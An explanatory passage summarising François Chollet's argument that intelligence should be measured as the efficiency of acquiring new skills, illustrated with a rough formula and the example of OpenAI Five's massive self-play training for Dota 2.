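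François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the coloured-grid puzzles in the MIT study of reasoning times, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Anyone with enough data can buy skill at a particular task. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is roughly

difficulty of the new situations it can handle ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

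averaged over many tasks. The laptop does badly on this measure, since it multiplies well only because its designers built the method in. Computing time is not part of the basic formula, though Chollet notes that a similar measure could count time or energy. In practice, the hardest part is putting a number on built-in knowledge and experience, especially for people, who start with whatever evolution has given them.

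Chollet's example of skill gained through a huge amount of training is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some teams well below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably. By Chollet's measure, the machine scores lower for needing 45,000 years of play, because people learn to play the game well in a few thousand hours.
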